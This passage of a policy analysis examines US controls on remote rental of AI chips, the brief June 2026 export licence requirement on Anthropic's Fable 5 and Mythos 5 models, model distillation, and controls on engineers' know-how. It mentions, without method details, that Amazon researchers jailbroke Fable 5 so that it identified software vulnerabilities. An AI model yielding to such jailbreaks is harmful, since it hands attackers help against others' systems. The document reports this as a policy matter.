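BIS also expects the manufacturer to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of its tenants. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than most export law, under which a seller is safe if it honestly had no reason for suspicion.

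The duty continues after delivery. If the Osaka data centre has no Chinese tenants when the servers arrive but takes on a large one two years later, the operator must get a licence at that point. A manufacturer that ships without a licence must tell the buyer about this duty in writing. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue serving them.

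BIS exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show someone. The supplier must report the arrangement, and a system that generates new content does not qualify. The exemption may matter a great deal, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is ByteDance. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, so BIS will need some way to check how they are being used. The rule's text is also inconsistent. Katten notes that its introduction gives operators who serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which would leave little of the exemption.

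BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what will count in an applicant's favour. It expects about a hundred more applications a year. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and it could still revise the rule.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) implies the same figure when it equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

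A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 trillion operations times 8 bits), so about 333 chips reach the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* similarly puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold.

A company that stayed just below the threshold could do useful research but not train a leading model. With 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. The threshold is also low compared with earlier rules. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

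A tenant might rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. If it networked the five sites to train one model, they might count as linked. But it could run a finished model separately at each site, with no link between them, and serve five times as many users as it could from one. The threshold therefore seems better suited to stopping large training runs than to limiting how widely a Chinese company can offer a model it already has.

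BIS reads the older rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers as already requiring a supplier to get a licence if such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing. Nvidia seems to have used a similar figure. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told operators in early November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow that advice, rent 4,900 of them to Chinese tenants, and exceed the new threshold six times over.

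### Controlling a service through a chip

In the Osaka example BIS still licenses the export of an object, but whether a licence is needed now depends on who will use the chip remotely. BIS has used end-use controls for decades, and in January it had already added conditions on remote users to its H200 licences. Jones Day describes the result as a requirement for licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

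The legal basis for controls gets weaker once a chip has been exported. Requiring a licence for a new shipment is ordinary export control. If a data centre operator later takes on a Chinese tenant, the chips don't move, but BIS calls the change of use a "transfer (in-country)". The 2018 Act gives this reading some support, because it defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

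The rule is hardest to defend when it applies to existing contracts. A data centre that has rented chips to ByteDance since 2024, and continues to do so, has not exported, re-exported or transferred anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS requires a licence here without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift. Chinese companies have booked so much of their capacity for years ahead that this doubtful part of the rule covers a large share of the renting BIS wants to stop. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and a court might well ask why it no longer thinks so.

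Many operators will probably comply whatever the answer. They need new chips every few years, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to restrict future exports to operators that ignore the deadline. Passing the bill would still be cleaner, because BIS could then regulate the rental openly instead of describing it as something that happened to a chip.

### Can anyone tell who the customer is?

Customer checks cost money, and much of the cost falls on companies with no Chinese business. The Osaka data centre must check who owns its tenants to prove that none is Chinese, and then give its supplier the results. Katten recommends that operators add audit and termination rights to their contracts, and that banks lending to data centres run their own export checks.

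The threshold spares operators from investigating every start-up that rents eight chips, and they usually know a good deal about a tenant that wants several hundred for years. If most of China's overseas capacity really is in three sites in Johor, BIS can also concentrate on a small number of operators.

Tracing ownership is a more serious problem. Shenzhen University used A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. It spent about $28,000, far too little to approach the new threshold, but larger customers can use intermediaries too. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that it diverted some to China. At one point Megaspeed was due to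 rent 68 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia.

The presumption of knowledge deals with data-centre operators that refuse to answer. It does much less about a tenant that lies convincingly, or an operator that would rather believe the lie. BIS would need investigators abroad and help from the host government, as it does with smuggled chips. Rented chips do give BIS an advantage, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a shipment of chips and the tenant has to keep connecting to it.

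The control's effect depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented computing that BIS stops would delay the growth of China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The estimate covers computing, not the quality of models, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously. The first reported effects are at least in the expected direction. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has postponed releases for lack of chips and that Asian data centres have spare capacity. Those reports date from within two weeks of the rule, too early to separate its effect from that of the Megaspeed scandal.

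### Renting as a source of leverage

A different objection is that the United States should prefer rivals to rent American chips because renting is safer than selling. Once Nvidia sells a chip to a company in Shenzhen, it has no say in how the chip is used. A rented chip stays with the cloud operator, which can see how much the customer uses and cut off access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role for cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation for a similar reason. Chinese developers who depend on foreign clouds also have less need to buy from Huawei, so a ban on renting would use up leverage that the United States might want in a crisis.

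Some evidence suggests that access can be withdrawn. In early November 2026, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

But cutting off a tenant stops only its next model. The tenant keeps any weights it has already downloaded, and a large training run may take just a few months, so it may finish one before it is cut off. An operator can count chips and hours, but it can't easily tell what a tenant is training without inspecting the data and code, which few customers would allow. Oracle, as an American company, has reasons to please the US government, but a Malaysian operator that gets most of its revenue from one Chinese tenant has a strong reason to keep that tenant. Until November, US officials could do little more than ask such an operator to cooperate.

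The leverage therefore depends on legal authority, which the new rule is meant to create. The objection is stronger against refusing every application than against requiring a licence. BIS could approve rentals subject to a size cap, regular reports from the operator and a right to suspend service. It has left itself free to do so but has not said whether it will.

The rule's treatment of data centres inside the United States raises the same question. According to ChinaTalk, the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, though it expects BIS to clarify the point. Virginia is the best place for Chinese training if the aim is to keep it where American officials can watch it and stop it. But if the aim is to leave Chinese developers with less computing power, the location makes no difference, and a tenant that loses its chips in Johor can replace them in Virginia.

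## The case for controlling access to AI models

A company that rents chips in Johor still needs data, engineers and several months to train a model on them. If it opens an account with an American AI developer instead, it can use a model that the developer has already paid to build, and so benefit from chips, data and skill it doesn't have. Advocates of access controls argue that if chip controls are meant to deny a rival the most capable AI, the government should license the use of the model itself.

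Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the gap in the older controls. When a model runs on an American server, people abroad can use its capabilities without the technology leaving the country. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in a power company's software, for example, doesn't need ten thousand chips or a copy of the weights if it can get a few good answers from the model.

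As with rented chips, the supplier can also withdraw access later, and a model's developer can do so everywhere at once.

### Misuse and copying

Supporters of access controls have two harms in mind, and different controls suit each.

Misuse means using a model to do damage, for example by asking it to write an attack on a computer network. A single answer from the model may be enough to cause harm. The developer can try to block dangerous requests and reserve the riskiest abilities for customers it has checked. An export licence helps only with foreign users, but a criminal in the United States can misuse the same model.

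In distillation, a copier sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The individual questions can be harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests won't catch them. The original model's developer has to look for unusual volumes and patterns across many accounts, and find out who owns the customer.

Copying is important to the argument because it makes the distinction between access and possession less clear. Once a user has trained a model on the answers of a developer's model, the developer can't switch off the copy by cutting off the user's access. The user still doesn't receive the original weights, though, and needs its own chips to train the copy.

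Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities in this way. Outsiders have a hard time checking these accusations because the developer holds the logs. Even the developer sees only the questions, not what the customer did with the answers. Sending many questions does not prove extraction, because a customer that runs a large automated business on the model does so too.

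### Eighteen days in June

The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

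At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the letter an order to suspend foreigners' access. The letter technically imposed a licence requirement, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no licence.

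The letter left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak", and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Accounts differ on how serious this was and what happened before the letter.

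David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), contrasts his account with Anthropic's. According to Sacks, the administration asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release.

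Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement that evening. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution.

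The government's motives were also in doubt. The Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June letter. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. The letter did not change the controls on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense for outside customers if the danger depends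 mainly on who is using the model, but less sense for an Anthropic engineer from France, who could now use Mythos 5 but still not the safer version.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his third letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones. He reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce. Anthropic said that day that it had restored access to both models, but later in July National Law Review described Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions. Both accounts may be right, since Mythos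 5 was never on general sale.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new cyber filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays an unconfirmed claim that officials also feared a group linked to China could access the models and copy them. If they did, the new filter gave them little reason to stop worrying, because it addresses misuse and does little to prevent copying.

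### The two legal grounds

In his first letter, Lutnick claimed two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.

But a model may not be "technology" in the legal sense. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not specify which items anyone would need Anthropic's models to develop, produce or use. Even the Diffusion Rule controlled only a model's weights.

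Four members of the House of Representatives also raised a procedural objection. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same part of the Act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

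The other power comes from the export regulations, which let BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern. But BIS used a rule about the military-intelligence services of a few countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review also notes that the letter never specified which military-intelligence uses were at issue.

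The government could reply that a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would be easy to evade. This argument would justify a worldwide ban only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop a spy who had an account. Rozenshtein says the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

### Is using a model an export?

Both powers apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, including releases to foreign persons. Rozenshtein finds that whether Anthropic exported anything when a customer in Toronto asked Fable 5 a question depends on what the government is controlling: the weights, the model's answers or access to the running model.

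The legal case is strongest for model weights. An engineer who handles weights directly probably receives controlled technology, if BIS has validly controlled them. But ordinary customers never see the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, so this theory covers only some of the developer's staff.

A model's answer can be an export if it contains controlled technology. For example, sending a user in Chengdu an explanation of a controlled chipmaking process requires the same licence whether it comes from a model or in an engineer's email. But this theory covers only particular answers, and in his letter Lutnick named the models without identifying any controlled information they might produce.

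Access is the hardest to fit into export control law. BIS had long told cloud companies that remote use was not an export, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act because it thought the law needed changing. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 does not see its weights, source code or design.

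The government's best argument is probably that if a user can rebuild a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then the answers may reveal the model. The Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though a skilled programmer can sometimes, with much effort, work out the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than object code.

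The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because a company that sends object code to another country is exporting software. For those users, a simpler and stronger argument is that Anthropic sends text to the customer and keeps the model.

The June letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the employees from the controls on Mythos 5 but kept the controls on the customers.

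Sanctions law may not be a better fit, even though the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Congress has barred the use of that law to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, used Fable 5 to build its software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*) and asked the judge to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party.

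Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law behind American sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company can't recover its position after losing the best tool for even a few weeks. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to OpenAI next.

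Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. An is-informed letter can achieve its purpose in two or three weeks, so a future case might also end without a ruling.

### Bans that developers impose themselves

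AI developers can turn customers away without an export law. OpenAI and Anthropic leave China off the lists of countries where they offer their models. Anthropic's terms also exclude companies majority-owned by firms from unlisted countries, wherever the customer is based.

A regional ban is based on location, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. An ownership ban does, if the model's developer can find out who owns the subsidiary. Neither ban would have stopped Legion's Canadian developers. The June letter covered them, but it would not have covered a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States.

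Developers also limit access by customer, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had first given officials a preview and told them who the partners were. National Law Review says OpenAI reportedly let the government approve certain customers.

A developer's own ban avoids the argument about what counts as an export, and the developer can change it in a day. But a customer who evades the ban mainly risks losing an account, while someone who breaks export law can go to prison. A developer also gives up revenue when it refuses a customer, and it can't make its competitors refuse the same one. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that a common rule would reduce the careful developer's disadvantage.

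### Is nationality a good guide to risk?

A control on "any foreign national" covers a Canadian programmer at a legal software company but not an American citizen working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. Some other export rules don't rely on nationality alone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that the American arms rules, like the dual-use rules on employees abroad, let some employers judge a foreign employee by contacts with particular countries.

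Checking nationality is also much harder for an online service than for an employer, which meets its staff and sees their papers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. According to HSF Kramer, the company changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect citizenship information. But a passport check when someone opens an account doesn't show who uses the account later.

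The most promising reply is to check organisations. Lutnick's second letter did this by approving a list of institutions and letting them share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees. Such a list is practical for a specialised security tool with a limited number of users, but it would be unworkable for a general assistant.

Checks on a company's headquarters and ownership also make more sense for preventing copying than misuse. A laboratory that wants to train a rival model has an address and owners to check, and it probably has to send enough questions to attract attention. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack may be anyone, and may need to use the model for only an afternoon.

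### Can users switch to an open model?

The other serious objection is that a foreign user who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July, CAISI judged another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Also in July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights. National Law Review, which collects these findings, also reports that Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models.

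Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts, conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They are probably right, but a control can be worth having even if it only delays that spread. In computer security, a head start of six or eight months is useful because defenders can use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good.

But the head start is wasted if defenders lose access to the model too. CEPA, a think tank, makes this complaint about the June shutdown, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Giving Mythos 5 to approved defenders first is a much better use of the delay than switching the model off for everyone.

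The Diffusion Rule did not control the weights of a closed model if it was less capable than the best open one. The same reasoning could be used to decide when an access control is worthwhile. The government would require a license only for access to abilities that no open model offers. Anthropic has proposed a similar way to judge jailbreaks, starting with how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools allow.

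If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would not have justified a control under this standard, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Mythos 5 is a stronger candidate for control, since Anthropic itself says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. The four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models had the ability that worried him, and whether his department had tested every model against the same standard.

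The standard works less well for copying. A model may be worth copying for its general skill even if an open model could give any one of its answers. The gap of six or eight months might also be longer if nobody had copied American models, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Limiting the number of questions from companies that won't disclose their owners would address copying more directly than a ban on foreigners, and would let Legion's developers in Canada keep their tools.

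## The case for controlling people and their know-how

A company that trains its own model on an American model's answers picks up some of that model's skill but doesn't learn how the developer built it. The engineers who built it do know, and they can change jobs. People who favour controls on staff argue that a government can guard chips, files and accounts and still lose a good deal of know-how if a rival hires someone who has already done the work.

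### The Bucy Report

The classic statement of this view is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy Report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led its task force. The board advises the Pentagon, which wanted to know how to keep its technical lead over the Communist countries. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than anything else a company could sell.

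The task force reasoned that a buyer gets only the use of a product and can rarely learn how to make it by taking it apart. But someone who acquires the know-how can make the product, improve it and go on to the next one, and the seller can never take the knowledge back.

The task force also thought that know-how moves best when the people who have it actively teach it. The receiver asks a specific question, tries out the answer, runs into a new problem and asks again, usually for several years. The report ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from the most effective to the least. (The "licences" here are a company's permission to use its patent or process, rather than export licences.)

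1. Turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run
2. Licences with extensive teaching
3. Joint ventures
4. Technical exchanges with continuing contact
5. Training in high-technology areas
6. Processing equipment with know-how
7. Engineering documents and technical data
8. Consulting
9. Licences with know-how
10. Documented proposals
11. Processing equipment without know-how
12. Commercial visits
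13. Licences without know-how
14. Products without maintenance and operating data
15. Undocumented proposals
16. Commercial literature
17. Trade exhibits

The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, although the four subcommittees largely agreed on it. It recommended tight control at the top of the list and little or none at the bottom. It also worried about Americans who went to Communist countries as consultants to set up factories, and about citizens of those countries who trained in American laboratories. Export law already covered any US technology they transferred, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never learn of the transfer.

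Many of the members worked for companies that wanted to sell more products abroad with less paperwork, so their employers stood to gain from their advice to free most product sales from controls. But some companies also made money by selling know-how, and the report's recommendations would have made that harder.

The report is better read as a case for adding controls on know-how than as a case against chip controls. The task force wanted to keep controls on products with significant military uses of their own, and on "keystone" equipment that completes a production line. An AI chip arguably fits both descriptions, since developers use it to make models.

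Congress took up much of the advice in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies, with an emphasis on design and manufacturing know-how. But the system did not become simpler, as Bucy had wanted. GAO's *Export Controls*, a review that year by Congress's auditors, found that the process for deciding what to control was still "unwieldy and time consuming". The Pentagon's list grew to hundreds of pages in the 1980s, and the product controls stayed too. Part of the trouble is that officials have to describe skills in words, and cautious officials will describe them broadly.

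### What an engineer takes to a new job

Much of this know-how is tacit, so it stays with the people who did the work. An engineer who has trained a large model may recognise signs that a run is about to fail, and will know which promising ideas her team tried and abandoned. She could write some of this down, but probably nobody has asked her to. The Bucy Report called such detail "hard earned and hard learned". According to the report, the knowledge was unlikely to leak by accident, but people could teach it.

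Liang Mong-song is the best-known example in chipmaking of an expert moving to a foreign rival. He worked for almost 20 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and helped develop its FinFET transistors. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion. He later became a chief technology officer at Samsung, TSMC's South Korean rival.

TSMC sued, claiming that Liang had given Samsung details of its 28-nanometre process and enabled it to overtake TSMC at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. According to Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive*, Liang at first won on appeal by arguing that a ban on working for Samsung violated his right to work. Taiwan's Supreme Court then ruled against him. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a law firm's account, says that the court barred him from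 working for Samsung until the end of 2015. It also barred him from revealing who worked in TSMC's research department, so that Samsung could not use him to recruit those employees.

That ban came six years after Liang left TSMC, and it lasted only a few months. By then Samsung was already making 14-nanometre chips. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which began mass production at 14 nanometres two years later.

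Nobody can say how much of this was due to Liang. TSMC had an interest in blaming him, and Samsung and SMIC had large engineering teams. Still, both companies made the same difficult step after hiring him, which is roughly what the Bucy Report would predict. The report also said that teaching works well only if the receiver has competent staff, a clear goal and the necessary equipment. Samsung and SMIC already had working factories when Liang arrived. A laboratory without enough chips would presumably gain less from hiring an expert in large training runs.

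### Licences for foreign employees

American law controls know-how mainly through the deemed-export rule, which can require a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. If a chip-design company in Texas wants to hire a Chinese engineer on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, it first checks whether any of the technology she would work with needs a licence. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) explains that the company must then state in the visa petition either that the engineer needs no licence or that it will get one before giving her access.

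If she needs a license, the company applies for her alone and attaches her résumé, which officials check for signs that she might pass the technology on. She has to stay away from the controlled work while they decide. They may approve her with conditions, such as limits on which files she can open.

A company can be fined about $374,000 or more for each violation of the dual-use rules, and an individual who breaks them wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. Upadhyay cites Boeing's $51 million settlement, which arose partly under the stricter rules on arms and covered the release of defence data to foreign persons as well as other violations.

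The rule does not cover published research or an engineer's general skill, which limits its use as a control on AI know-how. For a short time, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic went much further and covered the company's foreign staff whatever their jobs.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The Bucy Report also raised concerns about Americans who work for a rival. BIS addressed this in its October 2022 chip rules. Under the "US-person" rule, an American citizen or permanent resident needs a licence to support the making of advanced chips at a factory in China. This applies wherever the person lives, and even if the machines and materials have no connection to the United States, so an American engineer who maintains a Japanese etching machine in Wuhan may need a licence.

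The effect was immediate. Press reports that month described Americans leaving their posts at Chinese chip companies, and foreign equipment makers telling their American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Some of those affected were senior executives who were born in China, made careers in the United States and then returned.

The US-persons rule controls tacit knowledge more directly than the deemed-export rule does. BIS doesn't have to show that an engineer disclosed a particular document, because the work itself needs the licence. But the rule covers only US persons. A Chinese factory can replace an American with a Korean or Taiwanese engineer, if it can find one with the same experience, and an American who wants to keep the job can give up citizenship.

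Some people want other democracies to adopt similar controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Democracies Should Consider New Export Controls on Tech 'Talent,' Researchers Say* describes a 2023 proposal from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, for "export controls on talent". Governments would stop leading researchers from taking jobs running cyber, nuclear or defence programmes for countries such as Russia, China or Iran. The institute wanted the limits to be narrow, with public lists of the countries and research fields they covered. It also wanted special visas to let researchers move more freely among friendly countries.

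### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have more experience of losing chip engineers to rivals. They rely mainly on trade-secret law and non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for a set time.

Liang's case was important in Taiwan because, according to TIPLO, it was the first in which a court kept a former executive away from a competitor after his non-compete agreement had run out. Wu (2026) writes in *Taiwan*, a lawyer's guide for employers, that courts there treat injunctions under the Trade Secrets Act as separate from any non-compete contract. A company can therefore seek an injunction against a former employee who never signed one. TSMC still uses non-compete agreements. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that it sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president, on the basis of his agreement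 and said he had very probably leaked secrets to Intel.

Taiwan also punishes leaks of what it calls "national core key technologies". Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment, and got secrets from his former colleagues to help his new employer win orders. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in April 2026, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). Two other former TSMC engineers received three and two years. The court also ordered Tokyo Electron's branch to pay TSMC NT$100 million, about $3 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The law therefore applies even when the secrets go to a business partner from a friendly country.

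A 2022 amendment to Taiwanese law goes beyond punishing leaks. It requires people who work on these technologies with government funding to get permission before they travel to China.

In the same year, South Korea passed a law that lets a company with a designated "strategic" technology name its key specialists and agree with them on limits to joining a foreign competitor. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for the specialists' travel records. South Korean courts also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former memory-chip designer at SK Hynix from working for Micron, an American rival, until his two-year agreement ended a few months later.

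These measures mostly delay the transfer of know-how. A delay can be valuable in a fast-moving industry, because much of what an engineer knows is less useful to a competitor after two years out of the field. But the company has to learn about the move early and get to court quickly, which TSMC did not manage with Liang.

### China's published exit rules

China has gone furthest in restricting where AI staff may travel, but only part of its policy is public. That part is State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on entering and leaving the country that took effect on 15 September 2026. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, focused on safety warnings for tourists and mentioned "restrictive measures" only briefly.

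Under Article 4, the Ministry of Commerce or another central authority may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if the person has broken the rules on export controls or on importing and exporting technology, and if this may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The immigration authorities enforce the decision. According to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a legal commentary, the article requires an actual violation, so officials could not stop someone merely because of a job or an employer.

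Article 4 therefore works as a penalty, or as a way to stop someone from doing more damage. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the regulation sets no time limit for such a ban and that a traveller might get no advance notice. Officials had issued no guidance on how they would apply it. A separate provision sets a limit of six months to three years, but it applies to citizens who commit offences abroad.

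### What unnamed sources say about AI staff

The reported restrictions are much broader. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. The authorities reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. Universities, state companies and nuclear laboratories have faced such restrictions for years, but private companies mostly had not.

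In late September the same news agency reported that the approval requirement had spread to relatives. According to its story, carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives had to get permission even for short trips. The agency's sources didn't know whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to requests for comment on either report.

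The case of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, probably helps to explain Beijing's concern. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, but China blocked the deal in April 2026. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated. The deal would have put the founders, staff and technology under an American owner, and a control on shipments would have done little to prevent that. However, Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel restrictions were not necessarily a response to Manus.

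If the reports are accurate, Article 4 can't be the legal basis for the approvals, because people can be on the list without having broken a rule. An older immigration law is broader and lets the authorities stop any citizen from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests. Two long reports from one news agency are decent evidence that some people need approval, but poor evidence of how many do or how often officials refuse.

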